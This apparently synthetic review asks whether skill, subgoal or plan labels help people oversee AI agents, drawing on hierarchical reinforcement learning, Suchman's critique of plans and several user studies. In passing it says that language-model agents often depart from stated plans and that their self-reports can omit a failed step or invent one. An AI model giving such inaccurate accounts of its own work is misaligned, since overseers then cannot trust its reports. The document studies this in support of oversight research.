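# Does breaking agent behaviour into skills or subgoals help humans oversee it?

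## What does it mean to break an agent's behaviour into parts, and what would count as help?

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a game, a building or a computer desktop, where each action changes the situation for the next. Human oversight of an agent means following what it does, judging whether things are going well, and stepping in when they are not. This is hard because a robot may send new commands to its motors many times a second, or a software agent may click, type and run commands for hours, and hardly anyone can read such a record line by line. Researchers and product designers therefore often describe the behaviour in parts, such as named skills, subgoals on the way to a final goal, or steps of a plan. Any such description is a breakdown, which research papers more often call a "decomposition".

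Many people who build these systems assume that a breakdown makes an agent easier to understand, predict and correct. That assumption combines three separate claims: that people like the breakdown, that it is true of the agent, and that it helps people oversee the agent better. These claims need not all hold, since people may like a breakdown that is false, and even a true one may not change what they notice.

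### Policies, options and plans

Most of the exact vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At every timestep, the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, π, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. In this description, a single policy produces one action after another, and nothing groups those actions into parts.

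Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds a higher layer whose basic unit is the option, also called a skill. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I(s) is 1 if the option may start in state s and 0 otherwise. π is the option's policy, which picks the actions while the option runs. β(s) is the probability that the option stops on reaching state s. A hypothetical office robot that fetches parcels might have three options.

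| Skill | Where it may start (I = 1) | What its policy does | When it stops (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the mail room | Anywhere on the floor | Steers the wheels towards the mail room | 1 at the mail-room door, 0 elsewhere |
| Pick up a parcel | Beside the shelf, gripper empty | Moves the arm and gripper | 1 once the gripper holds something, 0.01 at every other step |
| Carry to the desk | Anywhere, gripper full | Steers the wheels towards the addressee's desk | 1 at the desk, 0 elsewhere |

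In the second row, the name "Pick up a parcel" doesn't fully describe the skill, which ends once the gripper holds any object, even a stapler. The skill also has a small chance of ending at every step regardless of what happens, so a robot that never grips anything will stop trying after about a hundred steps on average. The fact that a skill has ended therefore doesn't prove that it succeeded.

A hierarchical policy has an upper level that picks options and a lower level, made up of the options' own policies, that picks actions. In the simplest arrangement, called call-and-return, the upper level picks an option and waits until that option stops. A run of several hundred actions may then come down to a handful of choices, as Klissarov and colleagues point out, and a person could read those. Other agents may drop an option halfway through, combine several options to produce a single action,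 or let the upper level pick an action directly. A screen that shows one skill name at a time works well for call-and-return but rather badly for these other arrangements.

A subgoal is an intermediate state that the agent tries to reach on the way to its final goal. For the robot, "at the mail-room door" is a subgoal and "parcel on the right desk" is the final goal. Designers often train an option by giving it a subgoal and a separate, internal reward for reaching it. But the definition of an option doesn't require a subgoal. For example, an option could stop after fifty steps wherever the robot is, without heading for any particular state. In some agents, the upper level chooses subgoals, such as positions on the floor, instead of choosing from a fixed set of skills, and a single lower-level policy steers towards whatever position it receives.

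Language-model agents introduced the stated plan, the steps that the agent says it will take. "First I will go to the mail room, then pick up the parcel for desk 12, then deliver it" reads like the three skills in the table, but it is text, with no starting condition, policy or stopping rule. The model produces its actions afterwards, one at a time, and the plan is one part of the text it works from. Picking "carry to the desk" at the upper level of a hierarchical policy determines which lower-level policy runs, but researchers have to measure how writing "deliver it" affects a language model's later actions.

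### Where a breakdown comes from, and how it goes wrong

Designers can build the breakdown into the agent, the agent can state it, or an observer can add it afterwards. Its origin determines what sort of mistake to look for.

When the breakdown is built in, the software can report which option is running with little room for doubt, but the option's name is less certain. Some methods learn options identified only by a number or code, and Klissarov and colleagues note that training requires only that different codes lead to distinguishable behaviour. A person might then name option 7 "open the door" after watching it a few times. Learned options can also fail to match names the designer chose before training. Even a correct name can leave out something important. Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot that has a ready-made skill for opening doors but encounters a stuck door needing an unusual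 push and jiggle. The rigid skill may fail, while a display of the current skill would still read "open the door".

A breakdown that the agent states can be wrong in a plainer way, because the agent may not do what it said. Language-model agents often depart from their stated plans. The self-report, which is the agent's closing account of what it did, is also a breakdown that the agent states, and it can leave out a step that went badly or include one that never happened. An overseer can check these statements against the action log, the record that the surrounding software keeps of what the agent did. But a stated plan can match the log step for step and still give a wrong account of why the agent took those steps.

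The third origin is an observer, either a person or another program, who divides the behaviour into parts after watching it. Suppose the office robot has a single flat policy with no skills. Someone who has watched it for a week could still describe its runs as fetching, lifting and delivering, and that might be a good summary. But the robot has no internal switch between those phases. It may just follow the widest clear corridor, which led to the mail room every day that week. If somebody moves a filing cabinet and a different corridor becomes the widest, "it is going to fetch the mail" becomes false without warning.

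*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) makes a related distinction between intrinsic explanations, where the policy is itself readable, and post-hoc explanations, which researchers produce after training whether or not the policy is readable. The survey lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train a surrogate, a second, more readable policy that imitates the first. A surrogate is an observer's breakdown in the sense used here, because the original policy still chooses the actions however well the surrogate imitates it. Real systems also mix the origins. An agent's skills may be built in while a person names them later, in which case the boundaries between the skills are reliable but the names are guesses.

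### Why people expected breakdowns to help

Part of the expectation comes from psychology. In *Event structure in perception and conception*, Zacks and Tversky (2001) drew on philosophy, perceptual psychology and computer models to argue that events, like objects, belong to categories and have parts. These parts nest, so making breakfast includes making tea, which includes filling the kettle. Psychologists study this nesting by having people divide an activity into units while they watch it. Kurby and Zacks had younger and older adults watch short films of an actor doing everyday things, dividing them into events and describing each event as they went. Both coarse and fine divisions tracked changes in the actor's goals and subgoals. According to *Event Segmentation*, an article in Current Directions in Psychological Science, people divide activities automatically, and how they divide an activity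 affects what they later remember of it.

So goals and subgoals are a natural format for a human reader, and a breakdown in that format should at least be easy to understand and remember. However, the evidence doesn't cover machines. Those films showed a person doing familiar things, so viewers had a good chance of guessing the person's goals correctly. If people divide action by goals automatically, they will probably do it for an agent too, even when it has no such goals or has different ones.

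A second source is an analogy with programming, which Klissarov and colleagues develop. A programmer who calls a library function can think about the whole program without knowing how the function works inside, and skills would do the same for an agent. They extend this to human observers with the example of a robot finding its way through a building. The forces at its joints are very hard to interpret, but a person could follow and correct a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". They also write that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour, and that abstraction can obscure important details as well as show the broader picture. The analogy is weaker for oversight, because a programmer can ignore the inside of a library function that other people have tested, while an overseer is often there because nobody is sure that the skill works.

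Explanation is a later use of hierarchical methods, which Saulières notes were originally meant to improve performance and generalisation on tasks that can be split into subtasks. Of the 20 works on hierarchical policies that the survey lists, 12 focus on interpretability, and some of those attach human-readable symbols or natural-language descriptions to one of the levels. These labels may not help people do anything better, and papers in this field have often claimed interpretability without testing it on anyone.

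Xu, Huang and colleagues (2020) give a good example of a useful breakdown in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection*. They trained agents on two small exercises within the strategy game StarCraft II. In one, the player has to produce soldiers called marines, which first requires supply depots and then barracks. Xu and colleagues split this exercise by hand into four subtasks: build depots, build barracks, train marines with the buildings already in place, and finally complete the entire exercise. Of five trained agents, the best averaged a reward of 6.7 and the worst about 0.1. A separate learning curve for each subtask showed where the worst agent had failed. It had hardly learned to build barracks, and succeeded only occasionally, by accident, so it had no chance to train marines even if it knew how.

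According to the paper's abstract, the method enhances interpretability and offers an effective way of explaining the agents' performance. The evidence for this is the researchers' own reading of the curves. They had designed the subtasks and knew what each curve should look like, and the paper reports no study with other people. This is fair evidence that breaking a task into subtasks can help developers find which part of training failed, but it has no bearing on whether someone watching the finished agent play could tell what it was about to do.

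### Suchman's objection

The most thorough case against reading action through plans predates all of this work and concerns people. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made it in *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a report that became an influential book in 1987. It begins with two navigators. The European navigator charts a course in advance and spends the voyage keeping to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and responds to wind, waves, current and stars as they come. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe the course. Suchman argues that all purposeful action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, however much planning went before it.

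Suchman argues that plans are resources people use when they deliberate about action, but that they "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". Before the act, a plan has to be vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances. After the act, an account in terms of the plan leaves out the improvisation that got the job done. An analyst can always make a past action seem to have followed a rational plan, but Suchman thinks this reveals more about the analysis than about the action. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which is useful to a traveller who can also see the terrain but does not share the structure of the journey.

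Suchman's own case study shows what can happen when an observer relies on a plan to interpret somebody's actions. The observer was a large photocopier whose help system compared sensor readings with a stored procedure to choose which instruction to display next. Two users wanted four copies of a document of several loose pages. The display instructed them to load all the originals, but they loaded only the first page, as older copiers had required, and pressed Start. The procedure required only that the sensors register paper in the tray at that step, so the copier made four copies of page one and displayed the next instruction. The users took this as confirmation that they were doing it right. Every step had passed its check, yet the users and the machine were carrying out different tasks. The mismatch came out only when the users went to load page two while the machine was waiting for them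 to clear the tray. Suchman calls this pattern a garden path. A person who checks an agent's steps one by one is in the same position as the copier and can miss the same kind of mismatch.

Vera and Simon (1993) wrote *Situated Action* as a long reply on behalf of the research tradition that Suchman had attacked. Her 1987 book describes a canoeist who plans a route through rapids but, once in the water, drops the plan and falls back on skill. Vera and Simon find this implausible. They argue that people who do dangerous things in real time plan heavily, and that a canoeist likely to be forced off the plan would be foolish to set out. They concede that the book softens the claim on the same page by allowing that a plan may settle the starting position. Their main point is that plans are strategies for determining each action from current information, rather than fixed sequences of actions. On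 this view, a good plan for the rapids includes ways of recovering when the canoe drifts off line.

A rule that picks each action from current information is almost exactly what is meant by a policy. If a plan is such a rule, then plans do control action, and Vera and Simon are right. But a plan of that kind is far too big to show to anyone. Only a short list of steps fits on a screen, and that is much more like the sketch Suchman had in mind. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to about what an overseer would actually read.

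The objection is also stronger for some agents than for others. In a call-and-return agent, the upper level is built to control which skill runs, so Suchman's doubt applies only to what happens inside each skill. It applies more strongly to the stated plan of a language-model agent, and most strongly to a description that an observer adds afterwards. Suchman also warns, drawing on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that a self-report can be produced by the question that asks for it. Someone who dashes out of an office and is then asked whether they believed the floor continued beyond the door will say they did, though the belief may never have crossed their mind.

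### What would count as help

Help with oversight has to show up in what a person does, and researchers can measure it in several ways. They can stop a run partway, ask the person to predict the agent's next action or how the run will end, and compare the answer with what happens. They can also ask the person to identify the agent's goal. This is a separate ability, since someone may know that the robot is heading for desk 12 without knowing which corridor it will take, or predict its next turn without knowing where it is going.

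Measuring how well a person notices errors takes two numbers: the share of faulty runs they catch and the share of sound runs they wrongly flag. The first isn't enough alone, because someone who flags every run catches every error but is no use as an overseer. Overall accuracy can be just as misleading. If 5 runs in 100 are faulty, a person who approves all of them is right 95% of the time but catches no errors.

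Reliance is the measure closest to the purpose of oversight. A good overseer accepts the agent's action when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong action or answer is overreliance. Rejecting a right one is also an error, and may be the more common one where agents are mostly reliable, but overreliance is the error that lets the agent do damage.

These all differ from liking a display, trusting the agent, or feeling that one understands it, which researchers usually measure with rating scales. Ratings are still useful, because people are unlikely to read a display they hate. But if trust rises equally for sound and faulty runs, the added trust doesn't help people tell them apart, and it encourages overreliance on the faulty ones.

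An experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, which Suchman retells, shows how far people's feeling of understanding can be from the facts. Students asked a counsellor in another room about their personal problems and received only yes or no answers, which were random. The students still found sensible advice in them. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, they decided that the counsellor had since learned more or had some deeper purpose, or they reinterpreted what had come before. If asked to rate how well they understood the counsellor's reasoning, they would presumably have given high ratings, even though there was no reasoning behind the answers.

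An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what produced the behaviour. The random advice was plausible but could not have been faithful. A full printout of a policy's numerical parameters is completely faithful but convinces nobody. An explanation can also predict behaviour well without being faithful. The story that the corridor-following robot "is going to fetch the mail" predicted its runs perfectly for a week, but it did not match what produced them. An unfaithful explanation can keep predicting well as long as conditions stay the same, so tests on ordinary runs are a poor way to detect it.

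### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the office robot leaves the mail room with a parcel for either the east wing or the west wing, and observers have to guess which. The numbers here are invented. Without a label, observers are right 50% of the time. The robot then gets a small screen that labels its destination. Observers are right 90% of the time when the label is true, and the other 10% misread or distrust the screen. When the label is false, most observers believe it, and only 5% guess correctly.

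If labels are true with probability r, the observer's accuracy is

0.90r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.05 + 0.85r.

This is better than the unaided 50% only when 0.85r is greater than 0.45, so r must exceed about 0.53. If only half the labels are true, the observer's accuracy falls to 47.5%, because a false label lowers accuracy by 45 points while a true one raises it by 40.

Labels that are true in 95% of runs easily clear the threshold of 0.53. Accuracy is then 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.95, or about 86%, and a study that reported this average would call the screen a success. But the average doesn't show which runs have the false labels, and that is what matters for oversight. If 5% of runs are faulty, meaning that the robot takes the parcel to the wrong wing, the false labels might be spread at random across all runs or fall on exactly the faulty ones.

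| | Accuracy on sound runs | Accuracy on faulty runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Labels false in a random 5% of runs | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Labels false in exactly the faulty 5% | 90% | 5% | 86% |

The result in the bottom row can occur without bad luck or deception. If the screen shows the destination that the upper level picked, and the fault lies in the lower-level policy that steers the wheels, the fault itself makes the label false: the screen reads "east wing" while the robot rolls west. An observer would catch half of those faulty runs without the screen, but only one in twenty with it.

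Whether the screen is still worth having depends on how much harm a faulty run does. Over 1,000 runs, the screen adds 380 correct guesses on the 950 sound runs and loses 22.5 on the 50 faulty ones. The loss outweighs the gain if a correct guess on a faulty run is worth more than about 17 times as much as one on a sound run. It probably isn't worth that much for parcels, but a factor of 17 seems low for an agent that can move money or delete files.

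## Can people predict a reinforcement-learning agent better when they are shown its subgoals?

A clean test of subgoals would show two groups of people the same runs of one trained agent, label the agent's current subgoal for only one group, and ask both groups to predict what the agent does next. None of the main user studies has quite this design. Some compare one way of breaking down behaviour with another, some add subgoals together with other information, and some test a different kind of explanation, so what the comparison group saw matters as much as the scores.

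### Explaining one decision level by level

*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct contrast between a hierarchical and a flat explanation. It describes a robot that chats with several people at once and has to choose whom to address and what sort of remark to make, such as a question, an answer or an acknowledgement. The flat model picks one of ten combinations in a single step. The hierarchical model makes the same choice in stages. It first chooses between one person and the whole group, then between a new topic and the current one, and then picks the type of remark.

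These levels all belong to a single decision, whereas subgoals follow one another over time. "Address the whole group" isn't a state that the robot works towards over several actions. The researchers also trained the robot on labelled conversations rather than with reward. The study is still useful here because the task stays the same while the structure behind the explanation changes.

Nigro and colleagues explained the two neural networks' choices by fitting decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the networks. They fitted one tree to the flat model and one to each choice the hierarchical model makes. A language model then turned the tests into plain-English explanations of about 150 words. For example, one reason for the robot addressing both people was that it had recently spoken to both.

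Twenty people recruited online watched clips of the robot talking with two others. For four of the clips, they saw both explanations side by side and chose the one that better fitted the robot's behaviour. Of the 80 choices, 45 were for the hierarchical explanation, 23 for the flat one, 7 for both and 5 for neither. The preference was statistically significant; if people had no preference, a difference at least this large would turn up about 14 times in 1,000 (p = .014).

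This preference mostly disappeared when people rated the explanations separately. Satisfaction averaged 3.59 for the hierarchical explanations and 3.34 for the flat ones, a difference that was not significant, and scores on a second questionnaire were 4.28 and 4.18. Nigro and colleagues overstate the result when they write in their abstract that people rated the hierarchical explanations as more helpful.

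For the prediction test, the researchers paused four clips just before the robot spoke and showed an explanation of its coming choice with the answer blanked out. People guessed whom the robot would address and what sort of remark it would make. They also guessed for four clips without any explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between hierarchical explanations, flat explanations and no explanation. The paper describes the accuracies as comparable but gives no percentages.

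This is weak evidence that the hierarchy has no effect. Each person made predictions for only two clips with each kind of explanation, which gave 40 predictions per kind. If about half were right, accuracy would have had to differ by roughly 20 percentage points between the two kinds to be statistically significant. Nigro and colleagues point out that the robot's choices were also hard to predict, because several remarks may be reasonable at the same moment. Their best model matched the original robot's choice only 64% of the time on recorded conversations from a shopping mall.

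The two explanations may also have been too alike. The language model had to write both under the same two headings, how the robot decided whom to address and how it decided what to say. The flat model doesn't make those decisions separately, so people who read its explanation also saw the decision in parts, even though that breakdown was false. Seeing the decision in parts therefore can't alone explain why people preferred the hierarchical version. That version may have given better reasons, but the study doesn't separate the quality of the reasons from the structure.

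### Summaries made of tasks and landmarks

The closest recent work on behaviour over time is about teams of agents. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises what a team does when each agent has its own policy and sees only the nearby squares of a grid. In one setting, robots rescue victims, fight fires and clear obstacles.

Their method merges each robot's sequence of completed tasks into one diagram. A task that two robots did together appears once, with both of their names. An arrow from one task to another means that the first must come earlier. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown. The researchers proved that the diagram preserves the order of every robot's own tasks, so it accurately records what happened in a run, but it doesn't explain why the robots did it.

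Participants saw this information as a table showing which robot does each task, with a list of ordering rules. For comparison, they also saw a separate flowchart for each robot. Twenty people used both formats and answered six questions with each, such as whether one task must always come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the combined summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a difference of about one standard deviation (d = 0.96).

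However, the flowcharts also divided each robot's behaviour into tasks, so the experiment compares two breakdowns and can't show that a breakdown is better than none. It does suggest that people need to see how the team's tasks fit together. With separate flowcharts, people have to work this out themselves, and the flowcharts can mislead them because each robot's most likely sequence of tasks may not be part of the team's most likely plan.

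In a second experiment, 21 people read answers to questions about when a robot does a task, why it doesn't do one, and what happens next. The new answers separated what must happen from what may happen, while the comparison answers gave only what must happen. People did 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations better with the new answers on all three types of question.

Effects that large are rare in studies of explanation, and one sample question helps account for them. In it, people select every task that could occur after robot 2 checks the stairs. The new explanation, shown above the question, already lists the tasks that will come next and the one that may, so people could copy the answer from it. The comparison text left out the uncertain part. The "why not" questions were harder because people had to use an explanation of a failure on one map to judge whether the robot would succeed on another.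 This is closer to real prediction, although the explanation still included the missing condition.

A summary of typical plans also works best when the agents often repeat the same plans. In the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different plan diagrams. The study's interface showed the three most frequent plans, which would cover only 3 of the 100 runs there.

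*TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) used a stricter rule for choosing subgoals. It summarised a policy by its landmarks, defined as facts that must become true in every possible run of the policy that reaches the goal, and by the order of those facts. For the office robot, "holding the parcel" would be a landmark because every successful delivery requires it, but "in the east corridor" would not be one if some successful runs go through the west corridor instead.

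One advantage of landmarks is that the summary doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what the agent is trying to do. But the definition covers only runs that reach the goal. If the office robot sometimes leaves a parcel in the stairwell, those runs don't affect the landmarks, however common they are, so a person could read a correct summary and learn nothing about the failures.

Their user study examined which facts people choose when they summarise a policy. People tend to pick landmarks as subgoals, according to the abstract in the programme of ICAPS 2020, a conference on automated planning. This fits the psychological research in which people divided everyday activities by the actor's goals. The finding supports using landmarks as a natural format for summaries, but choosing facts for a summary is a different task from predicting an agent's behaviour after reading one.

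Language models can now produce such summaries easily. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) gave a language model written records of 50 runs by each agent in small grid worlds and had it describe the agent's policy. According to one summary, an agent turns towards the nearest key or door once it has found one. People preferred these summaries to video highlights and identified agents at least as well with them. But the summaries also covered the agents' speed and weaknesses, and they were text rather than video, so the study doesn't show that subgoals caused the result.

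### Telling people what an action is for

Earlier studies explained single actions by their consequences. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) explained an agent that played a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions. They drew a graph by hand of which quantities in the game affect which others, and a program learned the strength of those effects while the agent trained. If a person asked why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the answer would be that it was aiming for more supply depots and, ultimately, for destroying more enemy units and buildings.

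The researchers divided 120 people equally into four groups. People watched five clips with whatever explanation their group received, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned 0.

People without explanations averaged 8.53 points out of 16, only slightly more than the 8 they would have scored by answering "I don't know" every time. People given a simpler explanation, which named a variable that the action was likely to increase, averaged 8.97. Those given the causal explanation averaged 10.90, significantly more than either group. Those given a longer version that added the agent's smallest individual actions averaged 10.20, which did not differ significantly from any of the other groups, so there was no sign that the extra detail helped.

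"More supply depots" looks like a subgoal, but the causal group also saw the final goal, the reasons connecting the two and a diagram, so the study measures only their combined effect. It's also doubtful whether the explanations gave the agent's actual reasons. The learned equations describe how the game responds to actions, which can show why an action would be a good idea without showing why this agent chose it.

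Researchers raised this objection in a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They first asked 30 people to explain the behaviour of StarCraft agents in their own words. Most of the 240 explanations mentioned a future action that depended on the current one, such as an attack that required training marines first. They then built explanations that name this future action. One such explanation is that the agent is training marines to make an attack possible, because it has fewer units than the optimal 18.

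This comes closer to showing a subgoal than anything in the first study. Ninety people each went through three scenarios: one without explanations, one with causal explanations like those in the first study, and one with the new explanations. They made four predictions in each scenario, so each cell of the table covers 120 predictions.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Explanation that names the future action |
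|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build a base together with a human | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper gives two figures for one of the cells. The new explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the causal explanations only in the third, where the gap was 31 points.

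In the first two scenarios, people predicted what the agent would do next, but in the third they chose what to do next themselves to help it. A person who knows which action the agent is preparing for can prepare for it too, so it makes sense that the future action helped most there. Experiments in a kitchen game and in Minecraft study this kind of teamwork more closely. In the two prediction scenarios, the gains over the causal explanations were 7 to 10 points in the first and 9 in the second, and either could be noise.

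Even the 31 points can't be attributed entirely to showing the future action, because the new explanations also took their conditions, such as the threshold of 18 units, from a decision tree that imitates the agent's policy, whereas the older ones used equations about the game. Still, this is probably the best evidence in the group that people benefit from knowing what an action is leading to.

### Splitting up the reward

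*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) broke down the agent's expected reward instead of its behaviour. The agent played a small strategy game, repeatedly choosing one of four objects to attack. Bars showed how much reward of each type the agent expected from each choice, with separate bars for damaging enemy forts, damaging friendly forts and so on. Maps highlighted the features of the game that most affected those expectations.

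The study tested 124 people with no background in AI, who saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. After 14 of the agent's decisions, people described how it worked. Those who saw both displays gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = .005).

Eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, spotted a flaw in the agent. Its estimates included heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. The trained agent apparently never attacked a friendly object unless it had no alternative, so its behaviour would hardly have revealed the problem. A list of subgoals probably wouldn't have revealed it either, because the fault was in how the agent valued its options.

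Prediction accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. At three of the decisions, people with both displays did worst and those with neither did best. At one of these, people with neither display could predict correctly just by guessing that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. Some of those with both displays tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

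The same people could therefore describe the agent best and, at some moments, predict it worst. So a good score on describing an agent, or on answering questions about its usual tasks, does not prove that someone can anticipate its next move. This is also a reason for caution about screens that show subgoals, rewards and highlighted images together.

### Feeling that one understands

A survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) found only 16 that included a user study of any kind, as Towers, Du and colleagues note in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). Their own study tests whether people can tell what an agent is trying to achieve, and whether they know when they can't.

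Four agents learned to play Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Each agent received a different reward and so learned a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make vulnerable, surviving as long as possible, or losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people then saw explanations of an agent's behaviour at particular moments and chose its goal from the four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

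Every participant answered four questions with each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method. They stated their confidence in every answer and later rated how well each method had helped them understand the agent's goal.

| What people saw | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar moment from its training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
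| Text and a chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Text that named its next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Image that highlighted what most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

None of the four methods shows subgoals, so the study doesn't show whether subgoals would have helped. The two methods that go beyond the next action did best, which fits the StarCraft results. But they also differed from the others in medium and amount of information, and even with the video, people were wrong almost half the time.

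The third row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on ratings. People felt they understood the agent's goal about as well from the name of its next action as from the video, but with the name they were right little more than half as often, and did slightly worse than chance when they were very confident. The expected-reward chart came second in accuracy but last in the ratings, so a designer who chose by ratings would have preferred both of the less accurate methods to it.

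Confidence predicted accuracy only for the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. The exception was the five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were right. Across the whole study, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, so an overseer who checks only the cases that feel uncertain would miss many mistakes.

Accuracy also varied by agent. With the reward chart, it was 50.5% for the agent that tried to lose a life and close to chance for the other three. The life-losing agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it just by noticing the minus signs. With the video, accuracy ranged from 69.3% for the pills-and-ghosts agent to 40.5% for the dots agent.

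People also seemed to expect sensible goals. When they saw only the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "eat dots" 111 times, although each was correct for 100 of the 400 questions. They chose "lose a life" 86 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was playing properly, but say this needs more research. If they are right, that matters for oversight, because the agent that most needs catching may be the one whose goal makes no sense to the person watching. Even with the video, people recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life in only 45 of 100 cases.

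The study has limitations that could have lowered accuracy. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and the median time for the whole survey was only 14 minutes. The survey included comprehension questions but did not check later whether participants were still paying attention. Better instructions might raise the scores, but poor instructions would not explain why people felt so confident about answers they had given after a quick look at something confusing. Two earlier studies with different tasks, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

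Ratings can also fail to reflect a real improvement. In the first StarCraft study, causal explanations raised people's prediction scores, but people did not rate their understanding or their trust in the agent significantly higher. In the first experiment on robot teams, the combined summary helped people answer more questions, but they rated it higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness, even though Boggess and colleagues had told them how many questions they got right before they gave their ratings. Ratings also reflect other things, perhaps how familiar or tidy the format looks, which can make them too high or too low.

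A study of subgoals that measures only satisfaction, trust or felt understanding is therefore poor evidence about whether people can predict the agent better. The preference that Nigro and colleagues found is no reason to expect fewer mistakes.

### How far the results carry over

In these studies, explanations mostly help when they supply a fact needed to answer the question. For example, knowing that the marines are for an attack lets a person choose a useful action alongside the agent, and a list of possible next tasks lets them answer a question about what the agent may do next. There is much less evidence that arranging the same information in levels improves prediction. Nigro and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they had too few predictions to settle it.

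Telling people what an action is for seems to help them predict what an agent will do in a small game, but real oversight is very different. The StarCraft agents chose among four or five actions, and participants typically spent less than an hour with them. A software agent can take far more actions, but the person overseeing it may also have months to learn its habits. The experiments provide little evidence about which difference matters more.

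Researchers also made most of the parts by hand. They drew the StarCraft graphs, chose the levels of the talking robot's decision and decided what counted as a relevant task for the robot teams. Parts like these have sensible names, and in a small game researchers can check them against the data. Skills that an agent learns for itself may not have sensible names or be possible to check this way. None of the studies deliberately gave people a false subgoal, like the false labels in the parcel example, so they measured the benefits of mostly true breakdowns but not how much accuracy people would lose with a false one.

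## Do subgoal labels help people catch an agent's mistakes and work alongside it?

The strongest direct evidence that subgoal labels help people catch an agent's mistakes comes from an experiment by Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*. Studies of prediction usually ask people only to watch an agent. Overseers also have to reject bad suggestions, and many have their own work to do while they watch. The experiment tested subgoal labels under conditions closer to an overseer's.

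### A kitchen with an unreliable adviser

In the experiment's cooking game, the player is a chef who moves between five stations to gather, cut, cook, plate and deliver food. Each meal has a delivery time. An on-screen manager called Molly recommends one action after another, and a planning program makes a new plan whenever the player does something else. The player carries out every action, but deciding whether to follow Molly's advice is much like deciding whether to approve an agent's next step.

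Some players saw only the recommended action. Others also saw a causal link (what the action makes possible next) or a subgoal label (the meal the action is for).

| Recommended action | Causal link | Subgoal label |
|---|---|---|
| Chop the tomato | for the salad, pasta or veggie burger | for the salad |
| Move the salmon to the cooking station | to cook the salmon | for the teriyaki salmon |
| Finish cooking the broth | for the soup | for the soup |
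| Move to the gather station | to move the tomato | for the pasta |

Das and colleagues recruited 120 people online and dropped 15 who made no effort to play. The remaining 105 formed seven groups of 15. One group had no adviser. Three groups had an adviser that was always right, and three had one that was right about 85% of the time, with each group of three split across the three forms of advice. After a tutorial and a practice game, everyone played an Italian-themed game and an Asian-themed game with three meals each. The researchers warned players that the adviser might be wrong, and asked them to spot bad suggestions as well as deliver on time. Finally, everyone played one more game without an adviser.

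With the unreliable adviser, people who saw subgoal labels avoided more of the bad suggestions than the other two groups did, but the difference was statistically significant only in the Asian-themed game. The test statistics for that game imply an advantage of about one standard deviation over both bare actions and causal links. That is a large effect, but with only 15 people per group, the true advantage over bare actions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8 standard deviations. All three groups followed similarly high shares of the good suggestions, so the labels did not simply make people more suspicious.

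The researchers also measured the total lateness of the meals, which they called task cost. In both games, lateness was lowest for people who saw labels from the adviser that was always right, and significantly lower than for people without an adviser and people who saw causal links. The paper reports no significant reduction in lateness for any other group in these two games. With the unreliable adviser, avoiding more bad suggestions did not clearly lead to earlier meals.

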